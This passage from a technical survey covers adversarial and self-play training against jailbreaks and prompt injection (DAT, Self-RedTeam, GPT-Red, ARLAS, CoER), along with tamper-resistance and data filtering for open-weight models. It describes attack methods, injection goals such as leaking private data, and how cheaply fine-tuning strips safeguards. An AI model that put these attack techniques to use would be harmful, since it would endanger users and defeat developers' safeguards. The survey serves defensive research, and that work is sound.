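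$$R-\frac1n\sum_i \ell(x_i+\hat\delta_i)=\underbrace{R-\frac1n\sum_i\max_{\delta}\ell(x_i+\delta)}_{\text{coverage error}}+\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i\Big[\max_{\delta}\ell(x_i+\delta)-\ell(x_i+\hat\delta_i)\Big]}_{\text{search error}}$$

The search error is never negative. For a stored attack, it tends to grow during training because the model learns to resist δ̂_i, while other changes may still work. More search steps reduce this error but do not improve coverage.

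Hu and colleagues make this distinction in their February 2026 paper and treat the two errors separately. Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), improves coverage with a diffusion language model. Because this model learns prompts and replies together, it can start from a harmful reply and fill in prompts that might have led to it. Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts for each type of harmful request, tested them on the model they wanted to protect, and kept the 16 that worked best for each type. These 1,600 prompts stayed the same throughout training. To reduce the search error, DAT searches for new embedding perturbations around each stored prompt, as CAT does.

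The table shows attack success rates on Llama 3 8B for 100 harmful requests from a different dataset. As before, Best-of-N makes random changes to the request, and a diffusion model wrote the varied rewrites. The MixAT version in the table includes some GCG attacks in training.

| Training | GCG (%) | PAIR (%) | Best-of-N (%) | Varied rewrites (%) | Any attack (%) | Safe requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
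| None | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| Searched perturbations only (CAT) | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| Varied prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| Both (DAT) | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |
| MixAT with GCG | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |

Either half of DAT alone left 88% of requests open to at least one attack. Searched perturbations stopped the random changes but did little against new wording, while varied prompts did the reverse. Because an attacker who can choose among methods needs only one weakness, the share of requests open to some attack fell sharply only when training covered both. On Qwen 2.5 14B, that share was 93% with searched perturbations alone and 18% with DAT.

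DAT's lead over MixAT comes entirely from the varied rewrites; MixAT did better against GCG and PAIR. The same kind of generator produced those rewrites and DAT's training prompts, so the model had trained on this style of attack, though not on these requests. DAT may therefore do worse against rewrites from another source.

Both the number and the quality of stored prompts mattered. As Hu and colleagues increased the number per type of request from 1 to 16, the success rate of varied rewrites fell from 54% to 22%. With the models adjusted to answer equally many safe requests, the rate was 61% when they instead used the 16 least effective prompts out of 1,000, which was higher than with a single effective prompt.

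They also proved a bound on the coverage error. If the absolute loss never exceeds M, and the diffusion model's prompts differ from the true distribution by an average of at most ε in total variation distance, then the worst-case risk estimated by training on unlimited diffusion prompts is off by at most 2Mε. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. With M = 1 and ε = 0.1, the error is at most 0.2. But nobody knows ε for real harmful prompts, and the bound assumes a perfect search around each prompt.

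*MIXAT* had found a similar pattern when combining rewordings with CAT. On Llama 3 8B, at least one attack succeeded on 70% of requests after training on rewordings alone and on 82.5% after CAT alone. Alternating between the two reduced this to 37.5%, and searching around the rewordings reduced it to 25%. Adding a few GCG attacks lowered it to 15% but raised the estimated training cost from $8.30 to $64.20.

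### Training on short attacks to resist long ones

A developer who keeps searching for new attacks during training can reduce the computation by using shorter strings. Longer GCG strings tend to make stronger attacks but take longer to optimise. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* that the training length needs to grow only with the square root of the attacker's length. A developer would therefore double the training length to resist strings four times as long.

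Their proof concerns a much simpler model, a single linear attention layer that learns to solve regression problems from N examples in its input. The attacker appends M further examples and may shift each one by a limited distance. Because the inner maximum is hard to analyse, Fu and colleagues replace it with a formula that is never lower, and study training on that formula. For inputs with d coordinates, they bound the worst-case error after training by terms of order

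$$d+\frac{d^2}{N}+N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}$$

The last term stays the same if M_train grows in proportion to √M_test, but training on longer attacks still makes it smaller. Against an attack of length 100, the term is 10,000 times larger after training at length 10 than after training at length 100. The result assumes that the appended part is not much longer than the original input.

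Tests on five language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters gave some support to the rule. Fu and colleagues trained each model on GCG strings of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked it with strings of 5 to 120 tokens. The success rate of GCG attacks correlated with √M_test/M_train at above 0.7 on every model. Training on 20-token strings reduced the success of attacks of up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every case. Training Vicuna 7B took 13.8 hours with 20-token strings and 20.4 hours with 50-token strings.

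The rule was less reliable for attacks that the models had not seen in training. With two other methods of finding strings, the correlation was significant for only some models. Two more methods almost always failed against the trained models, whatever the length.

Training on longer strings didn't help against PAIR's reworded requests. On Vicuna, PAIR's success rate was 84% before training, 42% after training on 20-token strings and 55% after training on 50-token strings. On Qwen 2.5 7B, it fell from 71% to 20% after training on 5-token strings, and longer strings lowered it by at most another 3 points.

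## Trained attackers and self-play

SecPO searches for attacks on each training example separately. A developer can instead train a second language model as the attacker, so that success on one request makes success on others more likely. This is a form of automated red-teaming, which uses software to find a model's failures before outsiders do. The attacker writes a prompt, the target model replies, and a judge (a program or another model) decides whether the reply is a failure. Reinforcement learning then makes the attacker more likely to write prompts that succeed. If the target learns at the same time, the circling and mode collapse of GAN training can return.

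### Why trained attackers repeat themselves

Suppose the attacker uses attack a with probability π(a), and a succeeds against the target with probability s(a). Plain reinforcement learning maximises the sum of π(a)s(a). That sum is highest when the attacker always uses the most successful attack, however small its lead. In an idealised version of the training with step size η, the probabilities after t updates are

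$$\pi_t(a) \;\propto\; \pi_0(a)\,e^{\eta t\, s(a)}$$

If two attacks succeed 60% and 50% of the time and the attacker starts out using them equally often, it uses the first one 99.3% of the time once ηt reaches 50. A defender trained on this attacker's output then gets almost no examples of the second attack.

The early remedies changed the attacker's reward. Perez and colleagues, who trained such an attacker in 2022, added a KL penalty for diverging from the original model. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the best attacker in the example uses the two attacks 73% and 27% of the time. The penalty preserves variety that the original model already had, but doesn't reward anything new. In 2024 Hong and colleagues added a novelty reward that was higher for prompts that differed from earlier ones in wording and meaning. Later that year Beutel and colleagues first generated a varied list of goals,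 then trained an attacker to reach them in varied ways.

*Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games* (2024) trained an attacker and a defender together, with and without a diversity reward. In two of the paper's examples, the attacker trained without the reward asked nearly the same question about concealing a crime, while the attacker trained with it moved to other subjects. But an attacker can also earn a diversity reward by applying the same trick to a new subject.

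Attackers are also hard to train when their attacks rarely succeed. Many training methods compare a group of attempts at the same task, and the attacker learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. If one attack in a thousand succeeds and each group has eight attempts, more than 99% of groups contain no success. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives its attacker an adjustable bonus for randomness and puts extra weight on the few successes.

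Training the defender at the same time removes one cause of the repetition. As the defender learns to resist an attack, s(a) falls and the attacker has to find a different one.

### One model on both sides

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) train a single model to play both attacker and defender. Their method, Self-RedTeam, first appeared in 2025. As the attacker, the model rewrites harmful requests to look innocent and harmless requests to look dangerous. It then answers the rewritten request as the defender. In each role, the model reasons before it writes, without access to its reasoning from the other role.

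A judge model labels whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. The defender gains reward for harmless replies, for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, and the attacker loses the same amount. Without the harmless requests, the defender could win every round by refusing. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) also mixes in harmless requests for this reason. It trains the attacker and the defender in turn, freezing one while it trains the other.

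Liu and colleagues prove a theorem about a simpler version of the game, in which an unsafe reply earns the defender −1 and a safe one earns between 0 and 1. At a Nash equilibrium, every possible prompt gets a safe reply. Let V(A, D) be the defender's average reward when attacker A meets defender D, and suppose the equilibrium defender D* gave an unsafe reply to some prompt p. Then

$$V(A^*, D^*) \;\le\; V(\text{always send } p,\; D^*) = -1 \;<\; 0 \;\le\; V(A^*, \text{always refuse})$$

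The first step holds because the equilibrium attacker A* does at least as well as an attacker that always sends p. The last step holds because refusing is always safe. The defender could therefore gain by refusing everything, but no such gain is possible at an equilibrium.

"Safe" in this theorem means safe according to the judge model. The proof also assumes the defender always gives the same reply to a given prompt, while language models usually sample their replies. If safe replies earned the top score of 1, a defender could reply unsafely to p half the time and still average 0, and the proof does not rule this out.

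Liu and colleagues state that the theorem describes an equilibrium and doesn't guarantee that training reaches one. The average reward is linear in each player's probabilities, as in the game with payoff xy, where plain gradient steps circle the solution instead of reaching it. Their training also adds rewards for format and for preserving the intent of each request. They interpret these rewards as limits on the players' policies, and one limit bars the defender from refusing harmless requests. The proof uses a defender that refuses everything, which this limit excludes, so it would need another defender that is always safe, such as one that never confuses harmful and harmless requests.

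### Self-play against training one side

An attacker trained against a frozen defender did collapse. When GPT-4o sorted the attacks into 35 tactics, 86.3% of that attacker's prompts used the same one, while no tactic exceeded 30% under self-play. The effective number of tactics, which gives common tactics more weight, was 1.9 with the frozen defender and 4.6 with self-play. Many of the collapsed attacker's rewrites also lost the intent of the original request.

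The next table shows how self-play affected a Qwen 2.5 14B defender. The first four columns of figures give attack success rates on fixed sets of jailbreak prompts. The chat score is how often a judge preferred the model's answers to a reference model's. "Extra examples" are ordinary conversations that the original model wrote, which help preserve conversational ability.

| Training | WildJailbreak (%) | WildGuardTest (%) | DAN (%) | HarmBench (%) | Safe requests answered (%) | Chat score (%) |
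|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2 | 16.9 | 21.7 | 13.1 | 95.6 | 36.9 |
| Defender only | 51.4 | 9.4 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 96.8 | 22.5 |
| Self-play | 27.2 | 5.4 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 97.1 | 21.0 |
| Defender only, extra examples | 50.5 | 12.2 | 10.4 | 8.4 | 96.9 | 35.5 |
| Self-play, extra examples | 37.2 | 8.0 | 10.6 | 6.4 | 96.3 | 38.1 |

Without the extra examples, defender-only training reduced failures 0.49 to 0.65 times as much as self-play, depending on the test, and adding them changed the range to 0.53 to 1.02.

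The static side of this comparison was weak because its 26,000 training prompts came from the plain harmful and harmless requests in WildJailbreak, and only the runs with an active attacker rewrote any of them. The gap therefore reflects both the benefit of training on disguised requests and the benefit of updating them as the defender learns. Static training on stored rewrites from a good attacker might have narrowed the gap. But fixed tests tend to make static training look better than it is, as they did with prompt injection.

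Liu and colleagues ran adaptive attacks only on the original models and the self-play models with extra examples. On the 14-billion-parameter model, PAIR's success rate fell from 21.8% to 10.8%. The success rate of X-Teaming, which spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation, fell only from 76% to 66%.

Self-play took 44% to 48% longer than defender-only training because the model also had to write the attacks. With the extra examples included, both took roughly three and a half hours on Llama 3.1 8B with four processors. Self-play's inner loop takes far less compute than the token searches of R2D2 or SecPO, since each attack is a single piece of generated text.

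### GPT-Red

OpenAI trained an attacker by reinforcement learning for its browser agent (*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025). In July 2026 it announced a much larger one, described in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026). Training started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent production model. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest safety training run on record.

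Each round starts with an ordinary task, such as searching the web or editing code, and a defender from a pool of models. The system picks a place where outside text enters the task, such as the body of an email, and gives the attacker, GPT-Red, a goal, such as leaking private data. GPT-Red can test drafts on the defender and revise them before it submits a final attack. The defender then continues its task with that attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward for reaching its goal, the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the task, and both models then update.

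Programs and language models check that the final attack changes only the permitted text and meets any limits on format or length. An invalid attack gets no reward. Without these checks, GPT-Red could win by editing parts of the task that no real attacker controls, and the defenders would train against the wrong uncertainty set.

In a smaller controlled experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against three kinds of attacker:

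- a language model with fixed parameters that wrote attacks from instructions,
- a similar fixed model that could also test and revise its drafts on the defender,
- an attacker that trained alongside the defender in self-play.

They tested the defenders on new direct prompt injections, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions. Self-play gave the fastest improvement and the best final robustness. The published comparison is a plot without stated values, so it doesn't show exactly what share of the benefit the frozen attackers provided. It also omits a frozen attacker already trained through self-play, which would be the most promising static substitute.

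The attacker and defender showed little sign of going in circles. Later versions of the attacker almost always did better than earlier ones against every saved version of the defender, whereas circling should have made some of them do worse against old defenders.

Runs with a single defender went less well, and the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. Attackers trained against frozen defenders beat their own targets but did worse on other models and were more prone to collapse. Wallace and colleagues report both findings without figures. Their remedy was to use many defenders with different weaknesses. In one test, they trained an attacker against nine models, and attacks that worked on one did not always work on the others. All nine were frozen, so varied defenders may be enough to keep attacks varied even if none of them learns.

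The resulting attacker, GPT-Red, found a working injection against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios in a recreated public competition, compared with 13% for human red-teamers, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026).

### How robust GPT-5.6 became

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In a held-out exercise based on the same competition, GPT-Red could test and revise its draft attacks on each model, with no safeguards running outside the model. Its success rate fell with each release since GPT-5.3, to below 4% against GPT-5.6. Resistance to direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning also rose, from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6.

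The held-out exercise was adaptive only in that GPT-Red searched for new attacks on GPT-5.6. GPT-Red was not trained further against that model, and GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-5.6's robustness ranged from just over 50% to 89% on the strongest stored attacks and on whole datasets and domains kept out of training.

Protection was also weaker against X-Teaming, another kind of attack. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that X-Teaming succeeded 56.7% of the time against GPT-5.6-Luna. This was the lowest rate among the several leading models tested, and the highest was 84.9%. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks and on attacks over several turns. OpenAI searched for jailbreaks separately, and GPT-5.6's system card reports more than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work on many requests.

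### Stored or refreshed

According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-Red wrote the injections for GPT-5.6 after its own training had ended. The attacker was therefore fixed and did not train together with GPT-5.6, although it had trained together with its earlier defenders. Wallace and colleagues also describe a procedure that requires existing attacks. They scored each attack by its average success against a defender model, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing.

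So GPT-5.6 learned at least partly, and perhaps entirely, from stored attacks. OpenAI doesn't specify in either account whether GPT-Red also attacked partly trained versions of GPT-5.6 and added the attacks it found to the stored ones. If it did, GPT-5.6 also learned from fresh attacks by an existing attacker.

OpenAI refreshes the attacker between releases. It has used successively stronger predecessors of GPT-Red on each production model since GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or GPT-5.3, according to the announcement. One compute-intensive search can then be used to train a whole model, much as SecPO's saved injections were used to train a larger model.

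ReSI automates a similar cycle. In each round, it attacks the current model with several methods, keeps the attacks that work and trains on them as a fixed set. It accepts the new model only if safety improves and the model still follows instructions and answers harmless requests well enough. Across four models, the average success rate of X-Teaming, an attack method not used to generate the training attacks, fell from 86.0% to 31.5%.

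### Populations of opponents in smaller experiments

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a kind of circling that a population of attackers is meant to prevent. An agent learns to resist one pattern of attack and forgets how to resist an older one. The attacker then returns to the older pattern, and the agent has to learn the defence again. The paper's method, ARLAS, trains the agent against attackers drawn at random from all saved versions. This sampling resembles the old remedy of averaging the points that the players visit. Each new attacker trains against only the latest agent, so it has to find attacks that still work.

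ARLAS trained Gemma 3 12B on web tasks in which injections try to make the agent leak a user's private details. Against the strongest ARLAS attacker, the original model leaked details 55% of the time. An agent trained only against the latest attacker leaked them 41% of the time, and the full ARLAS agent, trained against a population of attackers, did so 34% of the time, so using the population lowered the rate by 7 points. An agent trained on injections from an evolutionary search, with no trained attacker, reached 39%, which is 0.76 of ARLAS's reduction. This comparison probably favours ARLAS, since the test attacker came from its training.

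*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) kept past versions of both players. Its attacker can inject text several times during one task and adjust to what the agent has done. The table shows results for Qwen 3.5 9B on 1,187 test cases, averaged over three evaluations. All the agents faced the same trained attacker.

| Training | Attack success (%) | Tasks completed safely (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3 | 39.6 |
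| Fixed templates | 31.0 | 46.7 |
| Co-training, latest opponents only | 28.1 | 52.9 |
| Co-training, latest and past opponents | 25.8 | 54.8 |
| The same, then demonstrations | 0.2 | 76.2 |

Training against past opponents lowered the attack success rate by only about 2 points. Fixed templates, with no trained attacker, recovered 66% of the benefit of co-training with past opponents. Keeping past opponents helped the attacker more than the defender. In a separate comparison with one run per method, the attacker's success rate against the original model rose from 57.4% to 65.7%.

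OpenAI's evidence that scale and a population stabilise self-play is encouraging, but it is hard to tell which factors were responsible. GPT-Red had more computing power, more varied tasks, stronger starting models and a tool for testing drafts, and no published experiment changes these one at a time at that scale. The finding about single defenders comes from preliminary runs and concerns the variety of attacks, while the 2 and 7 points measure the agent's failure rate. OpenAI also keeps GPT-Red internal, so outsiders cannot repeat the runs. In the smaller experiments, agents trained without a population still improved on the original model, which suggests that circling was not severe enough to ruin training. *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) seeks variety in the tasks and types of attack, and also reports better robustness without a loss of general ability.

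### Demonstrations collected under attack

The largest improvement in CoER came from a stored dataset. Zhang and colleagues had two stronger models carry out tasks while the trained attackers tried to mislead them. They kept only the runs in which the model resisted the attack and finished the task, added some successful runs without an attack, and fine-tuned the agent on the resulting 5,760 demonstrations.

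To separate the effects, they varied the agent's starting point and the attacks used to collect the demonstrations, while keeping the stronger models and the amount of data the same. The last column counts a case as a failure if any of eight attack attempts succeeded.

| Starting agent | Attacks during collection | Success, one attempt (%) | Success, eight attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Fixed | 15.0 | 23.0 |
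| Original | Trained attackers | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| Co-trained | Fixed | 9.0 | 15.0 |
| Co-trained | Trained attackers | 0.3 | 5.0 |

Fine-tuning the original model on demonstrations collected under fixed attacks did better than co-training alone, at 15.0% against 25.8%. When trained attackers supplied the attacks, fine-tuning achieved about 86% of the full method's reduction on one attempt, although the fine-tuned agent had never played against an attacker. This still required training the attackers. The stronger models also already resisted most injections, so part of the gain came from copying those models.

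The 0.2% figure also depends on the attacker. Zhang and colleagues froze the final agent and trained their attacker further against it, but the attacker's success rate never exceeded 0.6%. When GPT-5.4 wrote the injections instead, on a benchmark with new types of attack goal, it succeeded 37.4% of the time against the original model, 15.8% against the co-trained one and 14.1% against the final one. The demonstrations had lowered the success rate by more than 25 points for the co-trained attacker but by less than 2 for GPT-5.4. The co-trained attacker may have stopped improving because it had so few successes to learn from.

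## Open-weight models: simulated tampering against filtered training data

Once a developer publishes a model's weights (its trained parameters), anyone can download them and remove the model's safeguards by fine-tuning, and the developer cannot recall the copies. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on 300 harmful requests with compliant answers. The models then complied with 97% to 98% of harmful requests in a cybersecurity test, although their internal states still separated harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly.

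For open-weight models, the adversary's move is a whole training run, and the uncertainty set contains all the weights an attacker can reach with a given amount of data and compute. A developer can simulate such runs in the inner loop, or use a static substitute and filter dangerous text out of the training data.

### Simulating a training run

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, took the adversarial route. Their method, TAR, first trains a model to turn hazardous text into random internal states. Fine-tuning easily undoes this safeguard, so a second stage trains the model against simulated attackers. Each update has four steps:

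1. Fine-tune a copy of the current model for 64 steps on data that an attacker might use.
2. At regular points along the way, measure how uncertain the copy's predictions are on other hazardous text.
3. Compute the gradients that would make those predictions more uncertain.
4. Discard the copy and apply the gradients to the original weights, along with a gradient that preserves ordinary abilities.

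If a is a simulated attack and a(θ) the weights it produces, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\lambda_{1}\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{2}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

L_TR is low when the attacked model's predictions are close to random, and L_retain is low when the model still works normally on other text. The formula averages over sampled attacks instead of taking the maximum, so an attack missing from the sample does not affect the result.

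The two players also have different losses. The attacker lowers its prediction error on hazardous text, while the defender raises the uncertainty of the predictions. When Tamirisa and colleagues had the defender raise the attacker's own loss instead, the loss rose sharply in the first few steps of the attack but was low afterwards.

TAR makes 750 updates, which adds up to 48,000 simulated fine-tuning steps. Computing the exact gradient would take much more. Danskin's theorem, which lets image training treat the attack as fixed, doesn't apply when the players have different losses, so the exact gradient has to include how a change in the starting weights alters every later step of the attack. For an attacker who takes K plain gradient steps of size α, it is

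$$(I-\alpha H_0)(I-\alpha H_1)\cdots(I-\alpha H_{K-1})\,\nabla L_{\text{TR}}(\theta_K)$$

where θ_K is the model after the attack and H_k is the matrix of second derivatives of the attacker's loss at step k. For a model with 8 billion parameters, each such matrix has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. Software can multiply by the matrix without writing it out, but it then has to store or recompute the intermediate models.

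TAR omits all the brackets and applies the gradient at θ_K directly to the starting weights. Suppose αH is 0.01 along one direction at every step and −0.01 along another. Over 64 steps, the exact formula multiplies the gradient by 0.53 in the first direction and 1.89 in the second, while TAR leaves it unchanged in both. The approximate gradient can therefore point in a noticeably different direction from the exact one.

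### Results and durability

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama 3 8B with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, whose multiple-choice questions cover expert knowledge related to weapons but are not hazardous themselves. The table shows accuracy in per cent on the biosecurity questions, where guessing scores 25. The last accuracy column shows the average over 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. RMU and LLMU are unlearning methods, which try to remove knowledge after training. RMU pushes the model's internal states for hazardous text towards a random vector, and LLMU raises the model's loss on that text.

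| Defence | General knowledge | Biosecurity, before attack | Biosecurity, after attack | Share of TAR's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 | 0 |
| RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 | 0.16 |
| LLMU | 65.5 | 29.9 | 61.3 | 0.26 |
| TAR's first stage only | 59.7 | 27.3 | 61.6 | 0.25 |
| TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 1 |

All the defences looked effective before the attacks, but only TAR kept most of its effect afterwards. It also lowered the model's general knowledge score by 12.6 points. TAR helped much less when the aim was to preserve refusals instead of hiding knowledge. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% of the time against the ordinary model.

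TAR's protection depended on which attacks its training included. An earlier version failed when attackers fine-tuned it on harmless text and then on hazardous text, which raised its biosecurity accuracy to 58.7%. Adding a 64-step version of that attack to training lowered the post-attack accuracy to 29.7%.

The first version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) reran three of the original 1,000-step attacks on a released TAR model, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the training data. In the original results, two of these attacks failed completely and the third reached about 45%. When each was run five times, all three exceeded 60% at least once, and an attacker needs only one success.

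Some attacks had failed because the gradients exploded in the first few steps and damaged the model. When Qi and colleagues raised the learning rate more gradually at the start and lowered it later, the attack worked consistently. This resembles gradient masking, since TAR had disrupted the attacker's optimisation but left the knowledge in place. TAR also had worse side effects than the original tests had suggested. Accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 74.4% to 4.8%, and the model often gave nonsensical answers to basic biology questions.

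Tamirisa and colleagues traced part of the discrepancy to a bug that made their test attacks reuse data orders from training. After they fixed it, the protection held across seeds for 500 steps but varied between seeds at 1,000. The figures in the table come from the corrected version, in which they claim resistance to hundreds of steps.

Vaccine and Booster need less computation because they train against small perturbations instead of long simulated attacks. Vaccine trains a model to keep its embeddings stable under perturbation, and Booster weakens the effect of a small simulated harmful update to the weights. Neither method removes knowledge from the model. Tian and colleagues class both as defences that developers apply before the model is fine-tuned.

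### Leaving the knowledge out

Language models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage in which they learn to predict text (*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 2026). O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, therefore filtered the pretraining text. A language model compiled a list of key terms from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. Any training document with at least two of these terms went to a small classifier, which determined whether to remove it. More than 90% of documents did not need the classifier, so the filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document with at least two of the terms, which was 8.42% of the pretraining set.

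O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering the data. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tasks. They also substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on biothreat-related text, more than ten times as much as the post-training baselines withstood.

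Those baselines were circuit breakers, alone and combined with latent adversarial training. O'Brien and colleagues left out TAR because it takes a lot of compute and is delicate, and because earlier studies had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged other abilities. They also consider the combined baseline similar to TAR, although it perturbs internal states instead of weights. The tenfold advantage was therefore not measured against simulated tampering, and it is unknown how much of TAR's benefit filtering recovers.

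Filtering probably does well because the attacker has to teach the model the missing material, which takes more training and a suitable dataset. After unlearning or TAR, much of the knowledge is still in the weights, and a short training run may be enough to make it usable again. Filtering also doesn't depend on assumptions about the attacker's optimiser or learning rate, so there is no simulated attack for the defence to overfit to. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the circuit breakers but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

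A developer who filters training data has to choose what to remove before pretraining begins. Filtering adds less than 1% to the compute only if the developer was already going to train a new model, whereas TAR can be applied to an existing one.

### Where filtering fails

A model that lacks a fact can still use it when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and tested the models with and without a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well when they had the passage. Adding circuit breakers made them much worse at using it, but no combination of defences held up when the models were fine-tuned and then given the passage with the question. An attacker who can find the right passage may not need the model, though a capable model could still help interpret or combine what the attacker finds.

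Filtering also seems to work poorly against toxicity and willingness to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data with toxic and harmful text removed. They found that these models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suspect that filtering works for specific facts that appear in a small part of the data, while a general tendency can arise without any particular document. For example, a model can learn to insult people from words that occur in countless harmless texts.

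Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, offer a related explanation for why filtered models can still learn to refuse: a model only has to recognise that a subject is unfamiliar. They removed medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and then trained the models to refuse medical questions. A model with individual medical tokens removed from its training text refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model and still answered other questions. When whole documents were removed instead, the model refused other questions almost as often as medical ones.

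### Evidence from 2026

Rathi and Radford also found that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. After token filtering, their largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Undoing token filtering took 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as undoing RMU, but undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many. Much of filtering's advantage over unlearning therefore depended on filtering individual tokens rather than whole documents.

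A developer can also train the model to do worse on the removed documents. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the pretraining text, then after every 50 pretraining steps took one step that raised the model's loss on some of the removed documents. This step uses the current model's gradient but doesn't simulate an attacker. The table shows how many million tokens of medical fine-tuning a model with about a billion parameters needed to match an unfiltered model's medical loss.

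| Defence | Fine-tuning tokens (millions) |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 |

Suppression made the attack about 20 times as long as it was with filtering alone, with almost no increase in loss on general text. The advantage was only threefold for the smallest model, which had 113 million parameters. But even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the pretraining data. Matching the unfiltered model's loss on medical articles doesn't restore all medical ability. In a longer attack, the suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the model with document filtering alone, though it ended level with the token-filtered one.

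The least encouraging results concern biology models. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters to predict missing parts of protein sequences, leaving viral proteins out of the training data. Filtering made the models, especially the larger ones, worse on viral proteins but hardly affected their predictions for other proteins. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences then restored almost all of the lost performance, and cost $47 to $79 in processor time for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it could become an obstacle for much larger models.

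Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100, based on the length of its fine-tuning attacks, at about $50 per run. O'Brien and colleagues describe their models as still resistant at that length, so full recovery might take longer, but they concede that a few thousand more steps would cost very little.

Neither estimate includes the cost of obtaining the data, which O'Brien and colleagues expect to be the main obstacle. Creating the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material may be harder to assemble. Most of the relevant protein sequences are already public, but restricting access to new ones could still help, because the filtered models learned little about the missing viral families from the families that remained.
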